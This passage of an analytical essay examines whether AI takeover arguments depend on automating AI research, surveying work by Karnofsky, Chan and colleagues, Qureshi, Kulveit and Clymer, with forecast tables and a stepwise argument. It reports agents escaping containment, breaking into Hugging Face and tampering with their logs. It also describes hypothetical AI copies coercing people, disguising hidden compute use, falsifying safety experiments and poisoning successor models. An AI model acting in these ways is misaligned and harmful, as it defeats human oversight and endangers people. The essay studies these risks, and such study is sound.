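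PASTA could be a collection of systems. Karnofsky imagines some that write papers, others that criticise designs or check papers for errors, and "manager" systems that allocate the work. This partly answers the objection that thousands of narrow products could not run a research project. Such products might manage it if companies also trained systems to coordinate them. But companies would have to train all these systems for research, so their success would not show that AI able to do most paid work could do research.

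Karnofsky also raises the possibility that PASTA could emerge as a by-product of training AI to make money, with research ability as one of several things the training required. This is the closest his essay comes to the inclusion claim.

The definition of PASTA covers much more than AI research. A system that could do all of a frontier company's research but couldn't design a manufacturing process would not count as PASTA, although it might soon produce a successor that could. Automated AI research could therefore arrive much earlier than a forecast for PASTA suggests. The definition also doesn't specify how large the speed-up has to be, so two people could agree on a date for PASTA while expecting very different rates of progress.

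### Research argued for on its own

In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI automates research before most other work. Chan and colleagues' September 2026 article has the same order but is an argument rather than a story.

Chan and colleagues argue separately that AI is on track to automate most AI research, that this could set off an intelligence explosion, and that an explosion would make people more likely to lose control of AI. For the first claim, they cite AI's progress at research tasks and AI companies' advantages in automating their own work. They report that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. They also list failures. For example, GPT-6 cannot complete some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

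Their argument about control is that people who leave the research process would lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. AI systems might take over the checking, but nobody yet knows how to rely on them for it. A system with goals its developers did not intend could then "poison" the development of its successors, or escape from the computers meant to contain it.

Chan and colleagues illustrate escape with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident is good evidence that agents can get around containment. But the agents were taking a hacking test, not doing AI research,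 so this danger can arise before AI automates research.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and researchers who no longer write code have more time to check results. It could widen the gap if companies employ fewer researchers, or if machines' results are harder to understand or too numerous to review. A takeover argument based on automated research has to show that the gap would widen enough for a dangerous system to get past oversight.

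Neither *AI 2027* nor Chan and colleagues' argument depends on inferring anything about research from the share of paid work that AI can do, so objections to the inclusion claim do not affect them. The difficulty of automating research taste is a much more serious problem for both.

### Starting from economic value

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, comes closer to starting from an economic definition and then assuming the step. Qureshi uses "AGI" for AI that matches people at "almost all cognitive tasks, or at least the most economically valuable ones". Her examples include advanced scientific research, running businesses and consulting. She describes enormous numbers of such AIs spreading through the economy, then writes that at some point "we expect AIs will be used to automate AI research and development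 itself".

The definition supports this expectation if "*the* most economically valuable" tasks are those that rank highest by value, since AI research may well be among them. It does not if the phrase is read like "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter, which means the greater part of that work. AI could do that much without doing any AI research. Anyone who moves from Qureshi's wording to the charter's, or from "almost all" to "most", needs an extra premise that the original wording may not have needed.

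Qureshi's article includes scientific research in its definition, so the step to AI research is short, and it would be unfair to call it a fallacy. Her case also does not depend on that step. She thinks that copying AI workers at scale could by itself bring unprecedented innovation, and that AI could threaten humanity's existence even without replacing many workers. In her account, automated research makes the transformation faster and more dramatic.

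### Arguments that do not need automated research

Karnofsky's later essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) makes an argument that relies on the number of AIs. He acknowledges the usual argument, in which AI improves itself until it has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers", but then supposes that AI never becomes much more capable than people. He assumes that around 2036 a company develops AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer.

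Training such a system would take far more computing power than running one copy. Based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware, so their numbers might grow into the billions.

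Karnofsky leaves the question of motive for later and assumes that the copies work together against people. They could persuade, pay or threaten human allies to rent servers for them, or use a company's computers for their own plans while making the machines appear to do useful work. With these computers, they could develop weapons and break into other systems. People would have to find the servers before they could try to switch them off.

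Karnofsky's conclusion doesn't depend on AI doing AI research. He assumes AI that can do all remote work, so it could do AI research too. For example, the copies could study how to use hardware more efficiently, which would allow even more of them to run.

A more recent description of advanced AI, in *The Adolescence of Technology* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a similar structure. Amodei expects that the resources used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, based on the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. Each copy could work at 10 to 100 times human speed, although the outside world might slow it down. Two million copies at those speeds would do as much thinking as 20 million to 200 million people. The upper end approaches Karnofsky's figure, about nine years earlier than he assumed.

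*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a forum post by a self-described non-specialist, finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but doubts that it depends on hundreds of millions of AI copies. A smaller group of AI systems might be enough if it could break into military networks or design a deadly virus.

Karnofsky's argument, however, would need another premise if it started from the automation of *most* paid work. AI could do most jobs and still be poor at hacking, deception, military planning and weapons design, because only a tiny part of the workforce does these things for a living. A takeover argument that starts from most paid work and leaves out AI research must therefore replace the premise about research with one about the skills a takeover requires.

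Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is about AI that can plan, understands its own situation, and outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power. Scientific research is one such task, but persuasion and military strategy are others, so Carlsmith's argument does not require AI to do AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would kill everyone. Their claim is the same whether people or machines do the research that leads to it. Automated research matters to their argument mainly because it could make superintelligence arrive sooner.

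In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. Governments and companies have to give some weight to people's interests because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI replaced people in one role after another, those institutions would have less and less reason to serve them. What matters for this argument is the share of work that machines actually do, because a worker whom AI could replace but hasn't still has some bargaining power. The argument doesn't require AI research to be automated.

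### Carrying a date from one definition to another

People often use forecasts of AGI to judge how soon the events in a takeover argument could begin. This is an error when the forecast and the argument concern different kinds of AI. The expert survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how large the error can be. The institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) and members of the public in April and May 2026.

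Its definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents forecast when most of the expert panel would agree that such a system exists. The table lists their forecasts alongside those for other definitions.

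| What AI can do | Who made the forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Months-long AI research projects | Extrapolations reported by Chan and colleagues | Mid-2028 |
| Eight-hour software tasks, with 80% success | Superforecasters | 2028 |
| The same | Experts | 2030 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2024 | 2042 |
| AGI as the institute defines it, if it comes before 2100 | Superforecasters | 2047 |
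| The same | Experts | 2050 |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2024 | 2098 |

The dates span 70 years. Some of the difference comes from who answered and when, but some comes from the definition, since the institute's experts gave dates 20 years apart for two definitions in one survey. Someone who reads "AGI in 2050" and concludes that automated AI research is also 24 years away has used the wrong row, and the software row isn't right either, because writing software is only part of research.

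Full automation of AI research could come before or after the institute's date for AGI. AI researchers work in a mainly non-physical occupation, so AI that met the institute's definition could do at least 90% of their tasks. It might have been able to do all of them years earlier, as people who expect research to be automated first would predict. But AI could also meet the definition while failing at up to a tenth of researchers' tasks, which might include choosing which problems to work on. In that case, full automation of research would come later than AGI.

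It is also easy to miss that the table's median date of 2050 assumes AGI by this definition will arrive before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. A forecaster with these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. Under the same assumption, the chance of AGI by 2065 is 75%, so the forecaster's overall chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

An invented example shows what happens when someone transfers a probability along with the date. A forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will be able to do most paid work by 2040. If it can, the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that it will also be able to do frontier AI research by then. The chance of both is

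0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

A takeover argument that simply assumed the step would use 80%, twice as much.

But 40% is not the forecaster's chance of automated research by 2040, because it leaves out the futures in which AI can do the research but not most paid work. If *q* is the chance of automated research in the remaining 20% of cases, then

chance of automated research by 2040 = 0.40 + 0.20 × *q*.

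Someone who expects research to be among the last jobs AI can do would set *q* close to zero, for a total of about 40%, while someone who expects research to come first might set *q* at 0.7, for a total of 54%. The total can't exceed 60%. The 40% includes futures regardless of which comes first, such as those in which AI could do research in 2030 and most other work only in 2039.

The error can just as easily make automated research look too distant. Suppose the forecaster gave a 20% chance that most paid work would be automated by 2035 and a 50% chance that AI research would be. Anyone who applied the first forecast to AI research would put its chance at 20% instead of 50%. People can make this mistake whether they want to be reassured or to raise the alarm.

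### The argument with its premises written out

A takeover argument that starts from most paid work and goes through AI research needs at least these steps:

1. AI will become able to do most paid work as well as people and more cheaply.
2. Any AI that can do this will have the abilities that frontier AI research requires, to the degree that it requires them.
3. So AI will become able to do frontier AI research.
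4. The companies with the necessary compute will let AI do that research.
5. The research will produce AI that could overpower people before they have learned to control it.
6. Some of that AI will try to overpower people, and will succeed.

Step 2 is the bridging premise, and step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 moves from the claim that automation is feasible to the claim that it happens. Most of the usual debate about AI risk, including how fast AI would improve, is about steps 5 and 6. Someone can accept both of those steps and still reject the argument because they reject step 2.

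People who disagree about the inclusion claim can rewrite the opening steps to fit their own view and leave much of the rest unchanged.

| Version | What it assumes in place of steps 1 and 2 | Who can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| One more job | Nothing different | People who think research takes the same general abilities as other skilled work |
| Research first | Companies will train AI for research directly and succeed, whatever else it can do | People who expect AI to automate research before most other work |
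| Research late | AI will do most paid work, and people will go on improving it until it can do the research too | People who expect research to be among the last jobs |
| No research | AI will acquire the skills that a takeover requires, or will replace people so widely that they lose their influence | People with any view about research |

The research-first version is the easiest to check, because it concerns one job in a few companies. Evidence that AI is bad at hospital administration or bookkeeping has little bearing on it. The one-more-job version makes the forecasts of economic AGI important, but it depends on a weakly supported bridging premise.

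In the research-late version, people have more time to prepare, but Qureshi points out that AI systems have a better chance of gathering the resources for a takeover if people have already put them in crucial roles.

The no-research version removes steps 3 and 4 and changes step 5, because the dangerous AI does not come from automated research. It is compatible with the other versions, so rejecting the inclusion claim does not answer every takeover argument.

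### Separate thresholds for AI research

When AI companies plan for these dangers, they consider research ability directly instead of inferring it from an economic definition. Their safety frameworks describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do about them. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all covered the risk that AI would improve AI autonomously. Google DeepMind's framework referred to models "capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". A model could have that ability without being able to do most jobs, so a company has to test for it separately.

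Clymer and colleagues propose two thresholds, which came out of a workshop with 20 participants. AI agents cross the lower one when they automate most of a company's internal research and engineering, meaning that the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.

AI agents cross the other threshold when they can rapidly improve AI to the point of catastrophe, for example within a year. They must be able to do this with less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues define "catastrophe" as disrupting key government institutions or killing tens of millions of people. They say that agents may never cross this threshold, and that crossing it need not coincide with the automation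 of research.

The lower threshold matters because some dangers do not require full automation. Agents that do most of the research could falsify the results of safety experiments, insert harmful material into the next model's training data, or fail to report another system's bad behaviour. They could also use computers assigned to experiments for their own work. All of this could happen while researchers still chose every project. A takeover argument based on sabotage therefore requires that AI do much of the research, while one based on people no longer taking part in the research requires that AI do nearly all of it.

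### Two criticisms and how far they reach

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the idea of an intelligence explosion. He takes the singularity hypothesis to be that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement, and that this will bring a discontinuity in human history. If the hypothesis is false, a takeover argument that depends on a sudden leap in ability fails at step 5.

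The inclusion claim could still be true, since AI might do all frontier research and yet improve only slowly. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, halving each time. The total gain would never exceed about 21%, even though machines did all the design work. A defender of the takeover argument can also drop general intelligence and argue only about research skill and the abilities that come with it, as Chalmers does in his version with *G* and *H*. Karnofsky's argument from numbers doesn't require a leap in ability.

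Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, among others, for the point that good benchmark results may not make real work more productive, because organisations find it hard to fit new tools into what they do. AI that can do research tasks in a test might therefore not speed up a company's research. This objection applies earlier in the argument, mainly to step 4, and to anyone who treats a test score as proof that AI has taken over a job.

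Defenders can reply that AI companies know both the models and their own workflows well, so they face fewer of the difficulties Narayanan and Kapoor describe than other employers do. If so, these difficulties will delay automation in hospitals and accounting firms more than in AI companies. AI could then be doing most AI research while most other employers were still working out how to use it.
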